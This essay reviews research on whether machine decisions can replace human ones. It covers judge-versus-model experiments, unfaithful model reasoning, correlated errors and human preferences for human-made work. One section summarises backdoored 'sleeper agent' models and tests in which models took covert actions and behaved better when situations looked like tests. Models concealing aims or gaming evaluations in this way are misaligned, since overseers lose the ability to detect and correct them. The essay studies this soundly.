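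A second ground is people's interest in taking part and giving their reasons. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one official investigated. This is a good argument for letting people correct their records, but it is again about accuracy. Huq argues that if existing law doesn't protect an interest in taking part for its own sake in comparable situations, and nobody seriously objects, there is some reason to doubt that this interest can support a new right. That reason seems fairly weak, because people may have accepted decisions made on paper only because they assumed that a person was reading the paper.

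The third ground is that the state owes people reasoned decisions about them as individuals, even where another process would give the same result. It is the closest to Afrouzi's argument. Huq also rejects this ground, and he doesn't think transparency separates people from machines, since other people's minds are opaque too. The demand for individual treatment is also less clear than it sounds. Volokh observes that people distrust a witness who is a close friend of one side because they have learned from experience that such witnesses are often biased, which is a judgment about a group.

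The last ground concerns wider harms, such as a shift of power towards whoever controls the systems. Huq argues that these do not justify a general right either. A right that each claimant exercises separately does seem a poor remedy for a harm that builds up over thousands of decisions.

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. People could enforce it in court, and it would include protections for due process, privacy and equality. In statistics, a score is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the people with a score of 20% go on to reoffend, but Huq clearly means more than that. The woman could use this right to complain that nobody had tested the system on short medical reports, but not to challenge a system that passed every test and decided as a good caseworker would.

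Huq also says the state shouldn't use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict, as when no good measure of job performance exists, or where a decision involves ethical or morally charged judgments. The second limit is a large concession, because it would probably leave the decision to waive the man's debt to a person, and it rules out much of the machine use that worried Afrouzi and Purves and colleagues.

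Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reaches a similar verdict through a different argument. He considers the motives for the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". Verfassungsblog (2025) likewise criticises EU technology law for assuming that people are trustworthy and machines unpredictable, when the person overseeing a machine may contribute little beyond being present. Huq would improve the machine, whereas Adams-Prassl wants the law to give people more power over it. He told the Oxford Faculty of Law, in *The algorithmic boss*, that a human in the loop might be a good start but often won't work, because it doesn't necessarily protect anyone from bias or error.

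Adams-Prassl therefore looks for ways to involve people before, after and above the loop. In the benefits office, claimants' groups could have a say in the rules and the tests before the system decides any claims. An official with enough time and authority could hear appeals afterwards, and somebody above the loop could have the power to suspend the system. These measures would serve several of the aims behind the other arguments by giving the public some control and the woman a person to talk to. But that person could help her only if she noticed that the refusal ignored page two and had the energy to appeal.

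## Comparisons of how people and AI systems reach the same answer

Afrouzi stipulates that his syntax monster gets every ruling right without having any legal reasons. With a real system, researchers have to find out what the answers depend on, usually by changing one detail of a case and checking whether the answer changes. Two decision-makers can agree on many cases while responding to different details, so researchers have to vary those details separately to see the difference.

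### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. The briefs focused on one point of law. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions.

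The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, though law professors had expected it to matter more. The rates at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports that 91 students at elite law schools, by contrast, followed precedent and ignored sympathy.

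Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which behaved like the students. According to Tech.co's news report *Study*, GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases, compared with 85% for the students. Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to take sympathy into account. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

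Posner and Saran's online summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), attributes this formalism to the model's architecture, but an experiment on one model with a handful of prompts can't show that architecture is the cause. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the summary, and Posner and Saran lightly edited it.

When precedent also favours the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o and most of the judges would probably give the same ruling. Anyone who tested them only on such cases would conclude that they decide cases in the same way.

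### A car accident and two states' laws

The second comparison uses an experiment from *Law Matters* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022), which gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The judges had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. The accident happened in one of those states, and the people involved lived in the other. Some judges were told that the court was in Wyoming, and the others that it was in South Dakota. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's looser standard is to apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. In this case, the rule and the standard led to different answers.

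The judges' decisions gave at best weak evidence that the law made any difference, and sympathy had no effect this time. For a later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-5, which reached the legally correct result 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

With two possible answers, a score of 52% is about what judges would get by tossing a coin. It is also about what they would get by always awarding full compensation, if the law required a cap on damages in half the versions. In an earlier version of their paper, Klerman and Spamann noted with surprise that many judges did award full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap. The judges may have been careless, or they may have been consistently pursuing an aim of their own, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

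The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges. Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error, though they accept that a judge applying a standard may have been using the discretion it allows. Judges also normally have clerks to research technical questions like this one. GPT-5 might also have learned about the original experiment in training, since the paper came out years before the model did.

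### Law and fairness

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the conflict between rules and fairness more directly. In six experiments with short written cases and about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

Unlike the models, the people balanced law against fairness. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored fairness in their decisions and reasoning, and when told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules. Having to give reasons and seeing precedents each affected people's decisions more than the models'. The models became a little less rigid when told to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would decide, which is further evidence against attributing this rigidity to their architecture.

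If the benefits office used such a model, one line in the model's instructions could largely determine how much fairness counts in every claim. The policy would be easy to find and change, but nobody would weigh the woman's circumstances against the rules unless whoever wrote that line had found a way to make the model do it.

The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports something similar for criminal sentences, where every model tested was closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves were. The paper treats this as a sign of accuracy, arguing that the average is a conservative stand-in for the unknown correct sentence. That seems too generous. Averaging evens out one judge's bad mood, but if judges as a group are too harsh on some kind of offender, the average is too harsh as well,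 and a model close to it will still score well.

### Error or discretion

Irrelevant sympathy affected judges in at least one experiment besides the war-crimes appeal, which can make the models seem better at judging. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, researchers describe asking judges whether a jail could strip-search every new inmate. The judges were more likely to find the policy unconstitutional if the plaintiff was a student arrested at a protest than if he was a man arrested for a violent crime, although they knew the ruling would apply to all inmates.

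Posner and Saran lean toward the opposite view, that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a rule when following it would have bad results. They also argue that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the students did, so unless students are better judges than professionals, GPT-4o is the worse judge. Norton and Rapoport quote this argument with some amusement in *Cyber-U*.

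This argument is circular. Experienced judges are probably better than students overall, but judges can learn bad habits from experience as well as good ones. People disagree about whether responding to sympathy is one of the bad ones.

The judges' written reasons are more useful evidence. They discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's characteristics. If the judges thought sympathy was a good reason to bend the law, they could have said so, and a higher court could have considered it. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge, says in *Cyber-U* that she follows the law even when it forces her to create a bad precedent, but may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result. Other people can examine an objection like that, or a caseworker's open act of mercy, but not sympathy that changes rulings without appearing in the reasons. For that reason, the war-crimes results look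 to me more like error than wisdom. The car-accident results are less clear, because compensating an injured person in full is at least a recognisable aim.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a 2026 lecture in which Posner offers an explanation for the models' behaviour. He says that models learn from judicial opinions, which give the "official story" of how judges decide. If he is right, GPT-4o follows judges' account of how they decide more closely than judges do.

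Irrelevant details can still affect models' answers. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite work in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. According to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, a researcher named Chen ran more than 800,000 queries on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and showed that the models don't interpret texts as people do. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* found models more consistent than human jurors but similarly biased, for example in cases with multiple accusations. A model that ignores the irrelevant detail tested in one experiment can therefore still be influenced by another that the experiment didn't test.

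### Right answers on other grounds

*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) calls legal interpretation by current language models "an attractive facade with nothing behind it". On this view, the reasoning in a legitimate opinion starts from the legal sources and ends at a conclusion, and fluent text is not evidence that a model reasoned this way. This claim is hard to test in law because people disagree about the right method, but some experts in other fields publish their methods.

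NewsGuard's staff rate news sites on criteria such as whether they correct their errors and are open about their editorial practices. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, gave three models the homepages of 2,302 news sites, without NewsGuard's criteria, and asked whether each site was reliable. The models identified 85 to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rated unreliable, depending on the model. They were less accurate on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini rated a third of them unreliable.

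A homepage often doesn't show whether an outlet corrects its errors, so the models must have reached many of their verdicts in another way. Loru and colleagues asked them for the words that mattered most. For unreliable sites, these were often politically charged terms such as "deep state", while for reliable ones they included "local news". The models also marked down reliable right-leaning outlets substantially more often than reliable ones in the centre or on the left. This is what one would expect if they relied partly on vocabulary that usually goes with unreliable news. (The keywords are the models' own account of their verdicts, however, so they are weaker evidence than the pattern of mistakes.)

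As with the benefits system that relies on the length of medical reports, the people who suffer are those for whom the usual clue and the real reason lead to different answers.

### Tests of moral competence

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) makes a similar distinction in machine ethics between moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Most ethics benchmarks measure performance. Testing competence requires examining how a model reaches its answer, or what happens when the case changes.

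In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues objected that standard test cases already highlight the moral features. They scored answers on five abilities, including picking out the relevant features, weighing them and recognising when information is missing. On ordinary ethical vignettes, the models generally did better than non-expert people. When the researchers buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people. Real files are more like the second test because nobody has highlighted the relevant facts.

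Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic, though Seth Lazar worked on both papers. They reanalysed MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with philosopher-written checklists of the points a good answer should cover. In a sample of 100 cases, essays by three leading models covered about 68 to 72% of the checklist content. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists, as the philosophers had, the models' lists covered 84 to 89% of that content. The benchmark requires checklists to be general, but 44% of the philosophers' checklists were not. Rewriting those checklists raised the models' essay scores by 18 points on average.

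This shows that essay scores had understated what the models know, but it is less clear that it shows good moral reasoning. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 86% of the philosophers' points in its checklists, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its essays scored 54% against Gemini's 72%. Since the two models do about equally well on checklists, the checklist score probably measures whether a model can list the kinds of points philosophers mention. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that writing a checklist demonstrates knowledge, while an essay also has to organise it. Another AI model did the marking, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that such graders often apply their own interpretation of the criteria instead of the one in their instructions.

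Looking inside the models also gives a mixed picture. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which researchers could identify broad moral categories from a model's internal activity, which suggests that its answers reflect more than surface wording. But the same summary mentions models whose concrete judgements contradicted the principles they endorsed, and models that adapted their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts such failures as evidence against robust moral competence. This evidence does not establish that language models have no grasp of moral reasons, or that they reason as a careful person would.

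### Reasons given and reasons used

The office may not be able to check a system's process by reading the reasoning it writes out. In his lecture, Posner doubted that the reasons a model gives are what led to its decision, and developers' own experiments support him.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When adding the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, the written reasoning gave some other route to the same answer.

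An AI system can misdescribe how it reached an answer without any intent to deceive. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, which is how people explain addition in the texts it learned from.

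A model's written reasoning may be more trustworthy on harder problems. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that when a model can't do a task without writing out its steps, it has trouble hiding what it is doing from a monitor that reads them. A disability claim probably falls somewhere between tasks that require written steps and tasks that don't. A system might guess the decision from the claimant's form and then compose the reasons, or it might need to work through the activities one by one.

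People misreport their reasons too. Nobody would have guessed from the war-crimes judges' opinions that the defendant's character affected the rulings. (Each judge saw only one version, so the experiment can't show which judges this affected.) In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described asking passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and when the researchers asked about position, virtually all of them denied that it had mattered.

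A caseworker's explanation of why she refused a claim, like an AI system's, isn't a reliable record of her thinking, so requiring true reasons doesn't separate people from machines as clearly as critics of AI would like. The machine is easier to check in one respect. The office can remove a page from the claim file and run the system again, as many times as necessary, to see whether the decision changes. It can't run this test on a caseworker because she would remember the file.

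One advantage of a caseworker is that her colleagues know roughly how people go wrong, for example when they are tired or dislike a claimant, and can look for those mistakes. Nobody has comparable experience of what a new model will overlook.

### What a sample of old claims can miss

Knowing how the system reaches its answers matters most for claims that nobody has tested. If the system disagrees with a good caseworker on 1% of claims, a test on 200 randomly chosen old claims has about a 13% chance of finding no disagreement (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Over 10,000 real decisions, the system would still differ from the caseworker on about 100.

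A larger sample would help, but knowing something about the process would help much more. If all the disagreements come from claimants with severe needs and very short medical reports, a random sample of 200 would contain about two such claims, and might contain none. If the office suspects that the system relies on report length, it can pick out 20 of these claims and find 20 disagreements in an afternoon. Rerunning the system on shortened copies of long reports would work too.

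Knowing how the system reaches its answers also lets the office predict what will happen when claims change. If a new form encourages doctors to write less, and short reports on severe cases rise from 1% of claims to 5%, the system will get about 500 in 10,000 claims wrong. The office could predict this if it knew that the system relies on report length, but not from the old test results alone.

### The same mistake everywhere

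A small error rate can do more harm when many organisations rely on the same decision-maker. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a particular good applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same model and it treats the application the same way each time, the chance is one in ten.

If 100,000 good applicants each apply to all five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them, there are about 50,000 wrongful rejections whether the employers make independent mistakes or share a model. Independent mistakes affect about 41,000 people, nearly all of whom still get at least one offer. With a shared model, all five employers reject the same 10,000 people. An employer comparing the model with its own recruiters would see the same error rate, and so would have no reason to object.

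Human employers aren't independent either. Many might reject an applicant because of her accent or a gap in her employment record, so the true figure for people is above one in 100,000. But they usually differ enough to make applying elsewhere worthwhile. The same is true of appeals, because a second caseworker may notice what the first missed, while a second run of the same system probably won't.

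Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so having one check another catches fewer errors than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, and that models used as graders favour answers from models similar to themselves.

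Shared models can also spread a contestable view of the law. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* argues that choosing a legal model amounts, at scale, to choosing between competing philosophies of contract, and advises lawyers to check important advice on several systems. That would reveal where the systems disagree, but not the mistakes they share. Katz and Zamir found that models vary less than people, which helps a claimant who might have drawn a harsh caseworker but harms one whose circumstances the model always gets wrong.

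### The developers' case for oversight

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct them. Its reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without anybody realising, and people need to be able to find and fix the problem. Good outputs don't rule out such a problem, because a model with bad aims might also produce them as long as doing so served those aims.

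In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024), mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training afterwards didn't remove the behaviour. Anyone who tested such a model only with prompts from 2023 would have seen only secure code. The experiment shows that testing can miss hidden behaviour, but it doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by itself, because the researchers trained it in deliberately.

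In 2025, OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research published tests of whether models take covert actions, such as withholding information that a task required them to report. Extra training cut the rate of covert actions for OpenAI's o3 from about 13% to 0.4%. But the models' working text sometimes included statements that the situation looked like a test, and the researchers found that the models behaved better in those cases. Part of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the situations looked like tests.

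The argument can be put as a rough calculation. Let p be the probability that a model has bad aims that tests have missed, q the chance that oversight catches the resulting harm in time, and L the size of that harm. Oversight is worth having if p × q × L is greater than its cost. For a system that runs a power grid, L is so large that even a tiny p justifies a great deal of checking. For one that drafts refusal letters, the case rests more on ordinary mistakes than on hidden aims. And q matters as much as the other two numbers. A person who approves four hundred files a day without reading them has a q close to zero, so on this argument she is hardly worth her salary. (How large q is for reviewers who do try is a question for experiments on oversight.)

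One objection is that good outputs don't prove good aims in people either. A new caseworker may behave perfectly during her probation and start taking bribes once it is over. Nobody can inspect her motives, but her employer still lets her decide claims.

Certainty about motives is too much to ask, as the objection says, but the office knows more about the caseworker than her outputs. She has familiar human temptations and a record outside the office, and she can lose her job or go to prison. She also decides only her own claims, whereas a flaw in a model is present in every copy of it. These are differences of degree, and some of them could shrink if researchers learned to check a model's aims by examining its internal workings.

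Employers also put checks on people. Many offices don't let the official who approves a payment also set up the account that receives it, because one person is more likely to be dishonest than two people are to be dishonest in the same way. If an office had one copy of a model approve payments and another copy check them, every payment would have two signatures, but the same model would have made both decisions.

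## Experiments and surveys on how people value work said to be human or AI-made

The argument about the condolence letters rests on the assumption that the son prefers the colleague's. Psychologists have tested how common such preferences are, usually by asking people to rate the same picture or text. The researchers tell some of them, chosen at random, that a person made it, and tell the others that an AI system did. If the average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the label must be the cause, because nothing else differs between the groups.

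These experiments vary only what people believe about who made an item. In many of them the human label is false, because the researchers generated every text with a language model. The results therefore show how much people value believing that a person made something.

In *Art and Authenticity* (2012), George Newman and Paul Bloom asked people to value originals and duplicates. Duplication lowered the value of a painting more than that of an ordinary manufactured object. They explained that people look for a unique creative performance and physical contact with the artist in an original. A picture from an image generator seems to lack both, so some dislike of AI art may come from an attitude that existed before it.

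### Pictures

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of the experiments on pictures. De Rooij searched for work published between January 2017 and September 2024 and extracted 191 effect sizes, according to *Bias against AI art is so deep* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the news site PsyPost. Each effect size measures how much the label changed one kind of rating.

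The AI label had a small negative effect on sensory judgements, such as how colourful a picture is (16 effect sizes from six studies), and on emotional ones, such as how beautiful or likeable it is (94 from 27 studies). It had a moderate effect on judgements of meaning, which include the intention and skill behind the picture (49 from 26 studies). These three groups contain 159 of the 191 effect sizes.

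By a common convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation and a moderate one about half. Suppose two people rate the same picture, one told that a human made it and the other told that AI did. If the label had no effect, the person told "human" would give the higher rating half the time. A small effect raises this to about 56%, and a moderate effect to about 64%. So the label matters, but even with a moderate effect, the person told "AI" would give the higher rating about 36% of the time.

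The sensory result is the strangest of the three, because a picture's colours are the same whoever made it. A viewer who finds them duller under an AI label has either made a mistake or is using the colour question to express a general dislike. But only six studies measured this.

De Rooij concludes that the bias against AI art is unlikely to be a permanent part of how people experience art. The results varied between studies by more than he could explain. The bias was stronger among older people, and the evidence for it was stronger in online experiments than in laboratories and galleries. Many experiments also presented the AI as an artist working alone, whereas artists who use AI mostly treat it as a material. De Rooij told PsyPost that this framing may provoke fears about machines replacing people, and so a stronger reaction that has no clear counterpart in real life.

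The preference people show for human work also depends on whether they rate works or choose between them. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025) had 250 people rate art on a scale and 102 others choose between two works. The results conflicted, with the preference for human art appearing in the choices. Jacobs and colleagues think ratings of single works may not be sensitive enough to detect it. But choosing between two works can exaggerate how much people care, since someone who finds them almost equally good still has to pick one.

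### Stories and poems

The best evidence on creative writing comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, 2026), which reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024. In most of them, people read a poem or story by ChatGPT and rated it after being told that its author was either an AI model or a human, usually "a participant in a prior study". The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, so a story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would score about 4.7.

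Raj and colleagues spent most of the 16 experiments trying to make this penalty go away. Their *Online Appendix* records each attempt:

- They varied the text, comparing first-person with third-person narration, poems with prose, and sad stories with happy ones. None of this changed the penalty consistently. Alien characters reduced it in one experiment, but the next experiment didn't repeat the result.
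- They asked some readers to judge the writing as art and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. The penalty was about the same.
- They had people first read an article about the impressive emotional or cognitive abilities of AI, which made no detectable difference.
- They gave the AI a name and a gender. This made the penalty worse in one experiment, but two follow-ups found no such effect.
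- They described the story as the joint work of a person and an AI model. Readers marked it down about as much as a story by AI alone.

The result of the last attempt counts against the hope that a human in the loop will reassure the public. In the final experiment, 1,572 people read short stories that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022, presumably without AI help. The AI label lowered the stories' appeal ratings by 0.393 points, and the label "written by a participant using an AI model" lowered them by 0.390. A human author's work would lose as much appeal if it were given either label by mistake.

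The penalty is less universal than the summary suggests. In one experiment with 2,755 people, the label significantly affected ratings of enjoyment but not of creativity or quality. In another, people could give up a ten-cent bonus in exchange for another story, and the label made no detectable difference to how many did. Although ten cents is a very small stake, this was the only test in the series that involved money.

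Raj and colleagues suggest that readers rate stories labeled as AI-written lower because the stories seem less authentic. Whenever they asked readers how authentic a text seemed, the AI label lowered the rating, and once they adjusted for that rating, the remaining penalty was no longer significant. This does not establish that authenticity explains the penalty, because readers rated authenticity and appeal in the same sitting, and someone who already disliked a story may have called it inauthentic for that reason. In some experiments, how much effort readers thought had gone into a text explained the penalty just as well.

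Comparing two labels also can't show whether the human label raises ratings or the AI label lowers them. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) added a group that saw no labels. They used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each. The 556 participants saw the pairs with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels, and chose which passage better matched the named style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. Thirteen language models did the same task.

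| Who chose | AI text chosen, no labels | AI text chosen, correct labels | AI text chosen, swapped labels | Label effect (swapped minus correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The last column would be zero if people ignored the labels and 100 if they always picked the text labeled as human. People therefore chose mostly based on the text, and the label had a modest effect. They slightly preferred GPT-4 to Queneau in translation when the texts were unlabeled, but had no clear preference when the texts were correctly labeled.

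One of the styles was a lipogram, here a passage without the letter "e". The translation of Queneau followed the rule, and GPT-4 broke it nine times. Swapping the labels didn't help GPT-4 with human readers. Its version was chosen by 12 of 31 people when it was labeled correctly, and by only 6 of 33 when they thought a person had written it. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people rely less on the label when the text has something definite they can check.

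### Messages of sympathy

Empathic messages are closer to the son's letter. People often rate a language model's message higher than a person's when they don't know the source, but they tend to rate a message lower when they are told that a model wrote it.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants in which a language model wrote every reply. People found a reply more empathic and supportive when they thought it came from a human, as the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* reports, and some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately.

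The size of the gap depended on what kind of empathy the message offered. In a study summarized by Harvard's D3 Institute, researchers had the model write some replies that showed understanding of the person's situation, some that shared the person's feelings and some that expressed care. The label made almost no difference to how people rated the replies that showed understanding, but they rated the other two kinds as more empathic when the replies were labeled as human. This distinction is sensible, because sympathy requires someone who feels it, while an explanation of why someone is upset can be accurate whoever gives it.

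Other experiments compare messages that people and models actually wrote. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) ran two experiments, with 641 and 500 participants, who consistently rated AI-generated relationship advice higher in overall quality than human advice. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared AI replies with replies from ordinary people and trained crisis responders. Their 556 participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when they knew which replies came from AI.

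This is consistent with Rubin and colleagues' findings. If a model's wording raises its rating by one point and the AI label lowers it by a third of a point, the label has an effect but the model is still rated higher. The participants in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments were also reading messages addressed to somebody else, so they were judging the wording, whereas the person in trouble may want something from the writer.

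Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, put people closer to the recipient's position and let them choose between human and AI replies. In the first of four studies, 152 participants imagined themselves in 20 painful situations. In one, they arrive at their parents' house, having finally decided to tell their father how much they care about him, and learn that he has died in his sleep. Participants then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that really came from that source. Student research assistants had written the human replies, and GPT-4o had written the AI replies.

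Participants chose the human deck 57.1% of the time, and 57.8% of the time in a second study of 196 students. Yet in both studies they rated the AI replies higher, by more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. They also thought more effort had gone into the AI replies. Wenger and colleagues later repeated the experiment with crisis responders' messages, and then with replies commissioned individually for participants' own troubles. *Do people want empathy from AI?*, a plain-language account of the research, reports the same paradox across the studies.

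Participants did prefer human replies, but only modestly, as they still chose the AI deck more than 40% of the time. They may have made some of those choices out of curiosity or a wish for variety over 20 rounds. They also rated only the replies they had chosen, so the ratings of human and AI replies may come from different kinds of moments.

It can still be rational to choose the message one would rate lower. The ratings measured how caring or comforting a reply was. Someone can admit that a student's clumsy sentence comforted her less than a model's fluent one, and still want to hear from a person. The son might say the same about his father's colleague, who may not write well. But the research assistants were strangers instructed to respond to an imaginary death, so their replies had little of what makes the colleague's letter valuable. We can therefore infer little from the 57% preference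 for a stranger's reply about how strongly people would prefer a friend's.

Suspicion can also make human messages less effective. Wenger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people found a "human" reply less empathic the more they believed AI had edited it. If the son wonders whether the colleague used a chatbot, the letter may comfort him less, even though the colleague wrote every word.

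### Judges and other decision-makers

The participants in these experiments had nothing to lose from the text. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked people how fair they thought legal proceedings were when decided by a human or an AI judge. People rated the human judge as fairer, a difference the researchers call a "human-AI fairness gap".

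They also varied whether the parties got a hearing and whether the judge's decision was easy to interpret. Hearings and easily interpreted decisions both made the AI proceedings seem fairer and narrowed the gap, and in some comparisons people rated an AI judge as no less fair than a human one. The gap had more to do with doubts about whether the AI would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly than with doubts about whether the parties could speak or the judge could understand them.

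If that is right, most of these participants were worried about accuracy rather than something like role-reversibility, which even a perfectly accurate machine would lack.

The finding about hearings is useful to the benefits office, but the office could misuse it. Suppose the office lets the woman type in her account before the system decides. She may well feel that the process is fairer, but if the system gives her account no weight, the refusal will be the same. Perceived fairness is worth having because people are more likely to obey decisions that seem fair to them, but the office should earn it by reading page two.

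Opinion surveys usually don't tell people to assume the machine is accurate. In a Pew Research Center survey from December 2022, 71% of American adults opposed letting AI make the final decision about whom to hire, while 7% were in favour, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. The survey took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when few people had used such a system. People are more accepting of AI in a supporting role. Pew reported in September 2025 that about 70% thought AI should play at least a small part in looking for fraud in benefit claims. A claimant might reasonably object that such a system still determines whose claim is treated with suspicion.

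Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried to remove accuracy from the question. They described three AI systems to 150 Americans and asked them to assume that all three were equally accurate overall. The first system could not accurately report how it reached its decisions. The second reported its reasoning accurately, but that reasoning could feel foreign to people. The third also reported its reasoning accurately, and its designers had made it reason as a thoughtful, informed person would.

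Most respondents (86.6%) said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the system with human-like reasoning. It is very easy to say yes to such a broad question, so their choices in particular fields are more informative. A statistically clear majority wanted human-like reasoning in 5 of 16 fields, including bail, the allocation of medical resources, military targeting and advice on moral dilemmas. People were least likely to care how the system reasoned when it was forecasting the weather or scheduling team meetings.

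Keswani and colleagues asked people in more detail about AI in self-driving cars and the allocation of donor kidneys. More than a quarter of participants called it essential that the AI decide much as they would with enough time and information, and about another quarter called it very desirable. Of two easily understood versions of the systems, participants ranked the one with human-like reasoning above the one with foreign reasoning, even though they could adjust only the second.

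Some of this preference probably comes from the descriptions. "Thoughtful" and "informed" are more flattering than "foreign", and a fairer test would have compared a thoughtful machine with a hasty, prejudiced human style of reasoning. Participants may also have had a good reason to care about the process, even assuming equal accuracy, because people can more easily guess where familiar reasoning will go wrong.

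The survey also put participants in the role of users who receive the AI's recommendation or delegate a decision to it. The woman whose claim the office refused is in a different position, and she might not want the system to reason like a caseworker if caseworkers tend to assume that people like her are exaggerating. All three options were AI systems, so the results are evidence about which kind of AI people want, but only indirect evidence about whether they want a person instead.

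### What a preference can prove

A reader who rates a story lower after hearing that AI wrote it may simply be prejudiced. She may also be inferring something about its quality that she can't easily see for herself, or responding to something valuable that the story really lacks. All three would produce the same lower rating, so to tell them apart, researchers have to look at when the penalty appears and when it doesn't.

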